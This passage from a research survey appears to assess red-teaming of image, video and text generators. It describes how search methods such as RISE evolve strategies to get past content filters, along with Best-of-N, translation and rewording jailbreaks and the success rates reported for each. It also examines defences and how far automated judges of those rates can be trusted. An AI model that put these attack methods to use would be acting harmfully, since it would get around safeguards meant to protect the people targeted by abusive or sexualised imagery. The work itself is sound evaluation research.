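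RPG-RT can start without any successes, but it depends heavily on the starting prompts people give it. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that its variations on any one starting prompt were much alike, with an average similarity of 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for RISE. When they gave RPG-RT simpler starting prompts, it stopped succeeding.

### Evolving strategies

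RISE searches over strategies, as several of the 2026 methods for text models do, but its strategies turn a described scene into a request. The method has five parts:

1. People write a criterion, which is a precise definition of the violation with partial credit for near misses, and check the judge's scores against human ones. They also supply three to five scenes, each a sentence long, such as "a cat sits a spelling test".
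2. A language model writes a population of different strategies. RISE keeps sixteen such populations and lets them evolve separately.
3. The attacker model uses each strategy to write requests. The target draws three pictures for each request, and the request receives the score of the best one.
4. The program selects strategies with high scores, and the language model writes altered versions of them after reading which requests worked. Now and then a strategy moves from one population to another.
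5. When the search stops improving, the program fixes the five best strategies and uses them to write new requests. It gives most of its remaining budget to strategies that keep working, but still tries the others occasionally.

The attacker model is an openly available language model with its tendency to refuse removed. It needs no further training, so RISE doesn't need the stock of early successes that FGPI does. In a smaller experiment on the open image model, success fell from 2.87% to 0.56% without the exchange between populations.

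Most unusually, RISE scores a strategy by averaging the scores of its three best requests and ignoring the rest. Suppose two strategies for mocking cats each produce ten requests. Strategy A yields ten bland pictures that each score 0.3. Strategy B has seven requests blocked, which score 0, and three that succeed with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. RISE gives A a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.8.

| | Average of all ten | Average of the best three |
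|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strategy B | 0.24 | 0.80 |

An ordinary average favours A, which has never produced a violation. On a well-guarded product almost every request fails, so the average mostly measures how well a strategy avoids the filters. The easiest way to avoid them is to ask for something harmless. In the smaller experiment, scoring by the average of all requests gave a success rate of 0.92%, compared with 2.4% when scoring by the best three and 2.87% when scoring by the best five.

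With this way of scoring, the judge's mistakes are concentrated among the highest scores, because a strategy that the judge wrongly passes three times scores as high as one that produces three real violations. On DALL·E 3, the automated judge passed 24.4% of requests in the final stage, but people confirmed only 13.3%.

The human-confirmed rates for female nudity, the team's main test category, were as follows:

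| Product | Main search | Reuse of the best strategies |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI), default moderation | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not run |

These rates are per request. The rate per picture for DALL·E 3 could be as low as 4.4%, if each successful request produced exactly one prohibited picture. The reviewers were members of the team, which is a weakness, but they counted only explicit violations, not borderline ones.

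Reusing the best strategies roughly doubled the success rate on all three products where the team tried it. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in discovering a strategy, and anyone who obtained a finished one could skip that work. Kharlapenko and colleagues have withheld theirs. Even on GPT-Image-2, the strictest target, about one request in thirty succeeded in the final stage. A person typing by hand would rarely succeed at that rate, but a program can easily send enough requests to get through.

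### What a crowd finds

RISE can find only violations that someone has already defined. The Adversarial Nibbler competition instead invited the public to look for harms that developers hadn't thought of. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried it and 88 submitted results. They looked for prompts that seem innocent but produce unsafe pictures. In the cat example, such a prompt could mention neither cats nor stupidity and still produce a picture of a tabby in a dunce's cap.

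A participant typed a prompt and received up to twelve pictures from five models, DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each picture. If one was harmful, the participant submitted it, explained how the prompt worked, and named the type of harm and any group it targeted. Five professional raters then reviewed each submission. The participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and a bonus for variety multiplied the total.

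The bonus was meant to reward breadth, but a few people still dominated the submissions. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, much as a search program would, and supplied 37% of all submissions. Human review was slow. The competition collected 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures, and each pair received five ratings. At just over five minutes per rating, the review took more than 600 hours.

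People contributed knowledge that a program with a fixed criterion would probably lack. Some used phrases with a second meaning in one particular culture, and others found scenes that offend a religion without containing anything a filter would recognise. But the raters often disagreed with the participants about what was harmful:

| Type of harm | Submissions participants gave this label | Submissions at least three of five raters gave it |
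|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |

The figure for stereotypes shows that a crowd is better at finding possible examples of racism and sexism than at settling which ones count. It doesn't show that the participants were wrong about the other 404. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's views of bias depend on their background and experience, and say the raters were probably much less diverse than the participants.

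In the competition, automated text filters passed 32.8% of the submitted prompts even though raters judged them unsafe. Image filters missed harm in 9.9% of submissions, which supports checking the finished picture as well as the words. Participants submitted only prompts that had already given them a picture they considered harmful, so neither figure shows how often the filters fail in ordinary use.

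The competition eventually ran for four rounds and collected 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were unique. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) combines the two approaches by using 250 prompts from each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual content and violence) as starting points for machine-written ones. The researchers chose equal numbers to balance the categories, because the crowd had found eight times as many sexual prompts as hateful ones.

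### Harm that needs a sequence

A video can be harmful even if none of its frames is. For example, a classroom blackboard might show one word at a time until the words have formed an insult to cats. Miao and colleagues call this temporal risk and divide it into three kinds. The harm may come from a movement, such as a rude gesture made up of innocent positions, from a transformation, such as a cat at its desk slowly turning into a donkey, or from the order of captions and other elements, as on the blackboard.

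Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, a paper on defending video generators, put the difference in mathematical terms. Let S equal 1 for unsafe material and 0 for safe material, and let a video have frames v₁ to v_T. A filter that checks single frames computes

max S(v_t) over all frames t

whereas harm in a sequence requires

max S(v_t₁ … v_t₂) over all stretches from frame t₁ to frame t₂.

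The second value can be 1 when the first is 0, but it takes much more computation. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames but 28,920 possible stretches, so in practice a judge examines a small sample of frames together.

Zou and colleagues raise another risk, which comes from the generator itself. A request describes only part of a clip, and the model has to fill in what happens next. If the user asks for two cats quarrelling over a test mark, the model may generate a fight as the natural ending. The request contains nothing for a word filter to catch. The user may not have wanted any violence, although someone could also provoke this failure on purpose.

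Miao and colleagues built T2VSafetyBench to measure these risks alongside familiar ones. It has 4,400 prompts in twelve categories: 2,325 written by real users, 1,230 by GPT-4 and 845 by jailbreaking programs. They generated four videos per prompt on two commercial systems, Pika and Runway's Gen2, and two open ones. GPT-4 scored one frame per second from each clip, and at least three of 60 volunteers watched each video in full. The volunteers' ratings show how much depends on the type of filter:

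| Generator | Filters | Pornography | Political sensitivity | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | Requests only | 30.4% | 14.3% | 90.6% |
| Gen2 | Results only | 0.9% | 67.2% | 4.3% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Both | 1.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% |
| Open-Sora | None | 49.8% | 24.5% | 3.2% |

The two generators that checked finished videos blocked nearly all the pornography. They were bad at blocking political material, whereas Pika caught it by looking for keywords in the request. A political video may look like any other footage, so a filter that checks the finished video has little to detect unless it can recognise the people and the claim.

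The low figures for temporal risk are misleading, because three of the generators weren't good enough to produce the transformations and changing captions that the prompts asked for. Miao and colleagues gave the same explanation for the fairly low rates of discriminatory video, which ranged from 16% to 45%, and predicted that the danger would grow as generators improved. Tests from 2026 fit that prediction. Zou and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, which splits temporal risk into three categories, and Sora 2 produced unsafe video for 92% to 98% of the prompts, depending on the category. Kling 2.1, a commercial generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, did so for 20% to 42%, so generators that make better video are not necessarily as unsafe as Sora 2.

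### Starting images and sound

Many video generators let the user supply a picture for the first frame. Separate filters for the picture and the text can miss a harmful combination, because each input can be harmless on its own. For example, photographs of two rival politicians and an instruction to embrace could produce a convincing fake video of a meeting that never happened.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 such pairs in ten categories. The team collected the pictures from public datasets, had GPT-4o write matching instructions, and checked the results by hand. For scenes that need two people, they cut individuals out of separate photographs and placed them against one background. They tested three open models and two commercial ones, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo and Kling 1.0. GPT-4o then gave each video an unsafety score, which measures the degree of harm rather than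 the success rate.

| Model | Average unsafety | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 Turbo (commercial) | 17.1 | 46.9 |
| Kling 1.0 (commercial) | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| I2VGen-XL | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Open-Sora-Plan | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| CogVideoX | 44.5 | 66.8 |

Gen-3 Turbo was the safest but also made the worst videos, so it may have seemed safer partly because it failed to follow instructions. But Kling had a lower unsafety score than I2VGen-XL despite better quality, which suggests that its guardrails were partly responsible. Both commercial services rejected some inputs outright.

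Ma and colleagues also tried a text filter and an image filter separately, and report that the filters failed 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. The text filter caught about a third of the self-harm instructions and none of the misinformation ones. Some of the pairs are less subtle than the idea behind the benchmark, since an instruction to stab someone is plainly harmful without a picture. The misinformation result is more worrying because the wording of those instructions looks ordinary.

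Disguising the instructions usually made the videos less harmful. On CogVideoX, the average unsafety score for self-harm fell from 70.8 to 40.5 with one jailbreaking method and to 32.0 with another, because the model understood the altered text less well. This protection will probably weaken as models get better at understanding language.

Sound can also turn a harmless clip into ridicule. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (2024) argues that matching speech, text and video can reinforce one another and make a false message more believable. This is plausible, but the survey proposes it as a research direction and doesn't measure the effect. In both T2VSafetyBench and SafeGen-Bench, the automated judge received still frames, so it could not have detected harm in a soundtrack.

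### Two defences and what their tests reveal

TrajShield, the defence that Zou and colleagues propose, tries to predict a video before the generator makes it. A language model separates the request into the setting, the action and the user's purpose, then writes out a likely beginning, middle and end. It scores each stage for harmful content, for a dangerous change from the stage before, and for where the scene seems to be heading. The highest of the three scores becomes the stage's risk. If that risk exceeds the limit, the program rewrites the action from that point and leaves the setting alone. For example, the quarrelling cats would still quarrel but would not fight.

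To test it, Zou and colleagues sent 700 plainly unsafe requests, 50 in each of fourteen categories, to six current video generators:

| Generator | Unsafe videos, no added defence | With TrajShield |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 20.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 16.0% |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 15.6% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 18.3% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 18.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 17.6% |

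The middle column shows how often the generators complied with direct requests. Attacks designed for video raise this rate on most systems, but on Sora 2 the strongest attack reached 95%, barely above the rate for direct requests.

The Sora 2 figure, which includes a 96% success rate for pornography, is surprisingly high for a product whose developer describes filters on requests, frames and speech. Human raters came to nearly the same total as the automated judge, so a faulty judge probably doesn't explain it. But the paper's text attributes the 90.7% to Kling, which conflicts with its tables, so another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking. The results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On 50 prompts from a collection of real-world unsafe material, the same six generators produced unsafe video only 20% to 48% of the time.

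The evidence for the defence is stronger, because the comparison uses the same prompts and judge throughout. On Sora 2, a keyword list lowered the rate to 82.4%, ordinary rewriting by a language model lowered it to 51.6%, and TrajShield lowered it to 20.9%. Looking ahead therefore seems to help a good deal more than rewriting alone. Zou and colleagues also checked 300 harmless requests and found little loss of quality, but those requests described everyday activities, and over-refusal mostly affects requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a film student who asks for a fight scene might get an argument instead.

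*SafeCA* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) intervenes inside the video model. Such models typically begin with random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a component called cross-attention controls how strongly each word affects the picture. Liang and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts produce unusual patterns in this component, and the difference from normal prompts grows with each step. SafeCA records the range of patterns that harmless prompts produce and weakens anything outside it.

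SafeCA cut the attack success rate from 52.3% to 23.4% on the open model Open-Sora, and from 62.1% to 27.6% on CogVideo. T2VShield, the strongest earlier defence overall, reached 29.5% and 34.3%, although VideoEraser did better on CogVideo, at 31.1%. SafeCA adds only a tenth of a second per video, compared with 17 seconds for T2VShield. It noticeably changes harmless videos, which scored 0.34 on a measure where 1 means identical to the undefended version, but this doesn't necessarily make them worse.

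Liang and colleagues name Sora, Kling and Luma as commercial test systems but report separate figures only for the two open models. They give one example for Sora, in which they used the method to identify risky words and then rewrote the request. The full defence needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer of a commercial product could add it.

### Does any method work on text, images and video alike?

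Parts of the search carry over between media. Liang and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, a jailbreaking program for text models, and SneakyPrompt, one for image models, to attack video generators. When the generators had no defence, AutoDAN succeeded 61.1% of the time and SneakyPrompt 57.1%. Cao and colleagues tested RPG-RT on image and video models. Both results suggest that a program needs a suitable judge more than a new kind of search.

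*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* tests a method that makes random changes to a text, image or audio request and tries again until one version works. Its success rate averaged 70% across models and media. With 10,000 tries, it succeeded on 78% of text requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.6% when each request was made once without changes. The images and recordings were inputs to language models that replied in words. The results therefore show that a picture can carry a harmful request, but not whether the same method could get an image generator to draw a harmful picture.

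None of these studies ran one program against a text model, an image generator and a video generator under the same rule. Cost is one obstacle, since 10,000 tries per request would be very expensive for video. RISE may be the best candidate, because people give it only a criterion and a few scenes, which could describe a verse or a clip as easily as a picture. Its designers have so far tested it only on images.

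## Can a reported success rate be believed?

A success rate depends on how testers count attempts, what judges the outputs, and whether an output must be useful to the person who asked for it to count as a success. Changing any one of these can substantially change the rate, even if the outputs stay the same.

### How many tries make one attempt?

Because RISE counts the best of three pictures, a generator that breaks the rule in 5% of its pictures would get a success rate of 14.3% if the pictures were independent. In practice, pictures from the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If each request produced either three rule-breaking pictures or none, the best-of-three rate would be 5%, and if no request produced more than one, it would be 15%. Readers can't calculate the rate per picture from the best-of-three rate alone, so testers need to publish both.

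When only one try has to succeed, the reported success rate rises quickly with the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2023 study that compared two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the higher rate drew 392 replies to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the other drew a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The two rates are therefore very weak evidence of which method is better.

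A fairer baseline is the plain request, repeated as often as the jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies increased, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that gave 17 jailbreaks about as many tries on the same model, the best reached 88% and most of the others stayed below 60%. The studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% may not reflect a real difference. Still, most of those jailbreaks seem to have done no better than repeating the plain request.

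Some of the 160 requests weren't prohibited. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one of the ten requests in the political category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as if OpenAI's ban on political activities had failed.

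The number of tries can also decide which method comes out ahead. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed a rewriting method up to 25 replies per request and a story-based method one, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five, the story-based method led by 66% to 16%. (The change also left the rewriting method with one starting point instead of five, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

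### Checking the judge against people

Two numbers describe how well a judge works. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true violations that it catches. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured both by labelling about 1,300 pictures themselves. They sorted each picture into no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. For nudity on DALL·E 3, they had 189 labelled pictures, of which 53 were explicit:

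| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | about 3% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | about 13% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | about 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | about 29% |

The first three are judges from earlier research. NudeNet, a nudity detector, caught only about four of the 53 violations. InternVL2, a vision-language model, caught about 42, but it also flagged some 78 pictures that people hadn't marked as explicit. Two testers using these two judges on the same 189 pictures could therefore have reported violation rates of 3% and 63%, when the true share was 28%. Gemini, which applied the team's written criteria, came very close to the true share, but this was partly luck, because its 18 or so false alarms roughly cancelled out its 16 misses.

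The team deliberately included many pictures with high Gemini scores, so the 28% doesn't show how often DALL·E 3 breaks the rule. This choice may also make the comparison slightly unfair to the other judges, but it seems unlikely to explain a recall of 8%.

Even a single judge can produce several rates. Gemini gives each picture a score from 0 to 1, and the tester chooses the cut-off for a violation. In a set of 582 labelled pictures, 37% were explicit. A cut-off of 0.5 flags about 60% of the set, 0.7 flags about 45%, and 0.9 flags about 13%.

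A tester who knows the judge's precision can correct for false alarms. In RISE's test of graphic violence on DALL·E 3, the judge flagged 10.1% of requests, and its precision on labelled pictures of this kind was 0.53:

10.1% × 0.53 ≈ 5.4%

The correction can change how products compare. Google's Nano Banana 2 looked much worse on graphic violence than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 before the correction, at 54.9% to 38.1%, but the corrected rates were 20.9% and 19.1%.

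The 5.4% is an estimate, and probably a little low. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the violations the judge missed, about one in six for this category. The precision is also per picture, while the rate is per request, and a request with two flagged pictures has two chances of containing a real violation. The 0.53 is also uncertain, because the labellers agreed less about violence than about nudity (and least about hate).

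A judge that works well on one generator can fail on another simply because violations are rarer there. Chouldechova and colleagues express the rate that a test will show, on average, as

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built an image judge that was 91.8% accurate. That was good enough for the open image models they tested, where most prompts produced a risky picture. Suppose the judge makes mistakes equally often on risky and harmless pictures. On a well-guarded product where 1% of pictures break the rule, it would report about 9%, and nine in ten of its positive verdicts would be wrong.

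The formula also shows how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems appear different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems break the rule half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more violations on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Similarly, one team testing real models found that its judges often misclassified a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

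### How a search exploits a faulty judge

A faulty judge does more damage when a search program uses its scores to choose what to try next. Suppose the card company's judge counts any cat in a pointed hat as ridicule. Among the first thousand pictures, five show a cat in a dunce's cap and five show a cat in a wizard's hat. The judge gives all ten the same high score, so the program writes more requests like the ones that produced them. The filters block most of the dunce's caps but allow the wizard's hats, which are harmless. After a few rounds, nearly all the pictures counted as successes show wizard's hats, and the reported success rate has risen without any increase in the number of insulting pictures.

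Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this problem in three earlier methods. They ran each with its original kind of judge, then rescored the same pictures with Gemini. They tested RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 and the other two on an open image model with an adjustable filter.

| Method | Success under its own kind of judge | Success after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 100% | 0% |
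| FGPI | 55 of 75 requests | 5 of 75 requests |
| RPG-RT | 17 of 33 requests | 3 pictures in 990 tries |

Comparing RPG-RT's two figures exaggerates the fall in its success rate because they measure different things. The program made 30 tries for each of the 33 starting requests. If the three real violations came from three different requests, the rate per request fell from 52% to 9%, which is still a large drop.

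RPG-RT's own judge in this test was NudeNet, which had a precision of 0.67 in the calibration. By Gemini's count, at most three of RPG-RT's 17 successes were real. The 0.67 is based on only about six flagged pictures, so it may have been too high. But a search would probably lower precision anyway, because it selects outputs that score well with the judge, whether or not they are real successes. Precision measured on an ordinary sample is therefore a poor guide to precision at the end of a search. Training RPG-RT with the better judge raised its rate on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7% of pictures, so the faulty judge was one cause of its low rate, though not the only one.

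This rescoring warrants caution. Kharlapenko and colleagues work for White Circle, an AI security company, and poor results for earlier methods make their own look better. They labelled the pictures themselves, with minimal instructions. They describe their reproductions as best-effort. FGPI had no usable public code. RPG-RT's code was public, but the ten hand-picked prompts behind its original DALL·E 3 result of 31% were not, so the team used 33 others. RPG-RT depends heavily on its starting prompts, so this substitution could explain much of the gap.

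However, the team's reproductions of RPG-RT and three other methods came within four percentage points of the published results on open models, so they seem to have worked on easier targets. The rescoring is strong evidence that the old judges were unreliable, but weaker evidence of how well RPG-RT or FGPI would perform when run by their designers.

### When a reply complies but doesn't help

Many early tests of text models counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is a mistake. In one example, a reply boasts about breaking the rules and then only repeats the request in fragments. Two earlier automated judges scored this useless reply as a complete success.

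Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a language model with a scoring guide:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

StrongREJECT records whether a reply is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 0 to 1. A vague or incoherent reply therefore scores close to zero, as a refusal does. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by an average of 0.48, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01.

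Nguyen and colleagues show how much the scoring method can change a reported success rate. They translated harmful requests into less widely spoken languages, translated the replies back into English, and scored them in three ways. The success rate was 96.0% with a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following the StrongREJECT guide. They also read one target model's final replies to 50 requests and found that 31 merely translated the request into English.

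The classifier doesn't always give the higher success rate, however. For a method that wraps the request in a story, its rate was zero, while the language model's was 37.3%. Some cases remain unsettled even with the guide. In the team's test of repeated plain requests, the language model found a harmful reply to half of them, while one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%.

A judge that agrees well with people on one collection of replies can do badly on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five kinds of attack, including plain requests, on four open models and used a version of StrongREJECT to flag harmful replies. People read 6,642 of the flagged replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. They counted any reply that went along with the request as harmful, even if its information was wrong, so a stricter standard would have given a lower figure. Four other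 well-known judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

The "coin flip" in the title overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because every reply in the test had already been flagged by one judge, which removed most of the obvious refusals that almost any judge would get right. But a success rate counts flagged replies, so errors among those are the ones that matter here. They affect some methods more than others. Best-of-N sends large numbers of randomly altered requests, and each extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. It had the highest success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for precision.

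### Five judges instead of one

Franco, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried to reduce such errors with a panel of five judge models, each from a different company. During each attack, one model flagged apparent successes. The panel then reassessed all 6,840 flagged replies, and a reply counted as a jailbreak if at least four judges confirmed it.

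The judges differed widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0% of the flagged replies, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Franco kept every verdict, so it's possible to see what happens to the results under other voting rules. These are the rates for tree search and persuasion combined:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
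| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the safest model under every rule, so the finding that Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor doesn't depend on how many votes are required. The ranking of the other two models does depend on it. Opus 4.8 is the easiest to jailbreak if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 is the easiest if three or more are required, so Opus 4.8 probably produced more borderline replies. The unanimous result in the last row should carry less weight than the word "unanimous" suggests, because Gemini rejected four replies in five and its verdict largely decides the result.

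Agreement doesn't guarantee that the judges are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously about the replies to some requests but still disagreed with the human readers. Language models may share weaknesses, in which case adding more judges repeats an error instead of correcting it. Franco had no large human check of the panel's verdicts, though a small sample of confirmed replies was reassuring. About a fifth of those replies began with a refusal or a warning, then supplied what the user had asked for. A person who read only the opening lines would have marked these as mistakes by the panel.

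A panel that reassesses only flagged replies also can't find the violations that the first model missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the first model flags 60 of those along with 40 harmless ones. A perfect panel would throw out the 40 harmless replies and report a rate of 6%. The true rate is 10%, but the panel never saw the other 40 harmful replies. To estimate how many harmful replies the model missed, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged ones.

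This could affect the comparison between models as well as the overall level. For tree search on Fable 5.1, Franco used a different flagging model, and the panel confirmed 93.8% of its flags, compared with 54.4% of the flags for Opus 4.8 and 59.9% for Fable 5. The higher share may mean that this flagging model was stricter, and a stricter model usually misses more. If so, the published rate for Fable 5.1 understates its weakness by more than the other two rates understate theirs.

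### How much do jailbreaks spoil the answer?

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbroken replies were useless because the jailbreak made the model perform worse. They tested this by applying 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered harmful requests without them. The jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers from this one. The same jailbreaks lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. PAIR and persuasive rewording were among the few methods that still produced good answers to harmful requests.

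It's difficult to grade answers to dangerous questions, because few people know the right ones. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, mostly in maths and biology. They instructed or trained models to refuse these subjects, and for one model they reworded sums to be about things like bombs. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers:

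jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refused. A model that normally gets 90% of sums right and gets 45% right when jailbroken has a tax of 50%. The tax varied widely between methods, even when they overcame refusals about equally well. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers reduced accuracy very little, while PAIR and TAP, which reword the request, reduced it by up to 92% on maths. PAIR still did well in the StrongREJECT test, perhaps because a request for a hateful leaflet can be reworded without losing anything important, whereas a reworded sum can easily lose a number that it needs.

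More capable models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall, with losses of 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least demanding.

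These losses are on the low side for a casual user, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best result for each jailbreak, which is a reasonable way to represent a determined attacker. Losses may also be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment in which a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, the average loss was 40%. Still, the trend is clear enough that the team advises developers not to rely on jailbreaks to make the answers worse.

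None of these accuracy tests measures what makes a racist joke or a fake photograph harmful. A verse about stupid cats needs no correct facts, so a jailbreak could make the model much less accurate without making the verse any less insulting.

### What a report needs to state

Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues both recommend what testers should publish alongside a success rate. Most of it fits into a short table. Here is how RISE's result for nudity on DALL·E 3 looks when set out this way:

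| What to state | RISE on DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|
| Rule | Explicit female nudity, by a written definition fixed before the main tests |
| Attempt | One request, with three pictures |
| Success | At least one picture that a person confirmed as explicit |
| Effort | 2,500 pictures to find strategies, then 1,500 to reuse the best five |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash selected candidates; team members made the final decision |
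| Judge's accuracy on this target | Precision 0.67, recall 0.70, on 189 labelled pictures |
| Result for plain requests with as many tries | Not in the main results |
| Margin of error | None given |
| Success rate | 13.3% |

The judge's accuracy has to be measured on the same target and attack as the success rate, since precision can change with either. It also helps if the final judge is separate from the one that guided the search. In RISE, people made the final decision. A fair comparison of two rates also requires every entry to match except the one under study.

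The table has no result for plain requests, so a reader can't tell how much of the 13.3% comes from RISE's strategies and how much from asking several hundred times. It also has no margin of error. At three pictures per request, the 1,500 pictures came from about 500 requests, which gives a margin of roughly three percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because all the requests came from five strategies, and requests that share a strategy tend to succeed or fail together.

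Nguyen and colleagues also suggest publishing a curve of how success grows with the number of tries. Two generators could each reach a 13% success rate after a long search, even if one produced its first violation on the third request and the other on the three-hundredth. An ordinary user might well stumble on the first weakness but would probably give up long before finding the second.

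## How readily do these systems produce sexist and racist output?

"Sexist and racist output" covers at least four kinds of material. Abuse insults a group or presents it as dirty, dangerous or less than human. Discriminatory advice or decisions treat people worse because of their sex or race, for example when a model that ranks job applicants marks women down. Stereotypes appear after neutral requests, such as a request for a picture of a scientist. Sexualised images of women range from invented nudes to fake pictures of real people. These differ a good deal in the effort it takes to get them:

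| Output | Does it take a jailbreak? |
|---|---|
| Abuse and dehumanising material | Usually, on well-guarded chatbots and image generators. Direct requests often worked on video tools in 2025 |
| Discriminatory advice or decisions | Usually, if the user asks for discrimination. Not if the model's own bias affects an ordinary task |
| Stereotypes | No |
| Sexualised images of women | Usually, on well-guarded products. Not on weakly guarded ones, and some models sexualise women unasked |

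### Abuse and discrimination in text

Franco's test of three Anthropic models, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, has an "ethical and social" category of about 990 intents. It covers bias, insults and harassment, hate speech, and discriminatory behaviour. These are the confirmed success rates:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
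| Tree search | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| PAIR | 6.4% | 9.2% | not run |
| Persuasive rewording | 2.9% | 0.6% | 11.3% |
| Fixed templates | 0.1% | 0.1% | not run |

Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4.8 across the whole list of intents, but it was no harder to jailbreak in this category under tree search. Tree search also jailbroke both Fable models more often in this category than across the whole list, where it succeeded 5.0% and 8.8% of the time. This may be because novelists, teachers and moderators have honest reasons to ask for offensive text, whereas few people have an honest reason to ask for ransomware. A model that takes the user's stated purpose into account is therefore less likely to detect a false one when the request is for offensive text.

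Insulting or harassing speech was Fable 5.1's weak point. Tree search and persuasion together succeeded on 27.4% of attempts, compared with 12.6% for the whole category. For the other subcategories, the clearest figures come from the first version of the study, AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), named after the institute's initials. Its rates look tiny because they pool nine attempts per intent, and six of those nine were fixed templates, which almost never worked. Multiplying by three roughly removes the templates:

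| Subcategory | Opus 4.8, as published | Fable 5, as published | Opus 4.8, without templates | Fable 5, without templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 2.3% | 1.9% | about 7% | about 6% |
| Insulting or harassing speech | 3.1% | 5.8% | about 9% | about 17% |
| Hate speech | 3.0% | 1.8% | about 9% | about 5% |
| Discriminatory behaviour | 0.4% | 1.1% | about 1% | about 3% |

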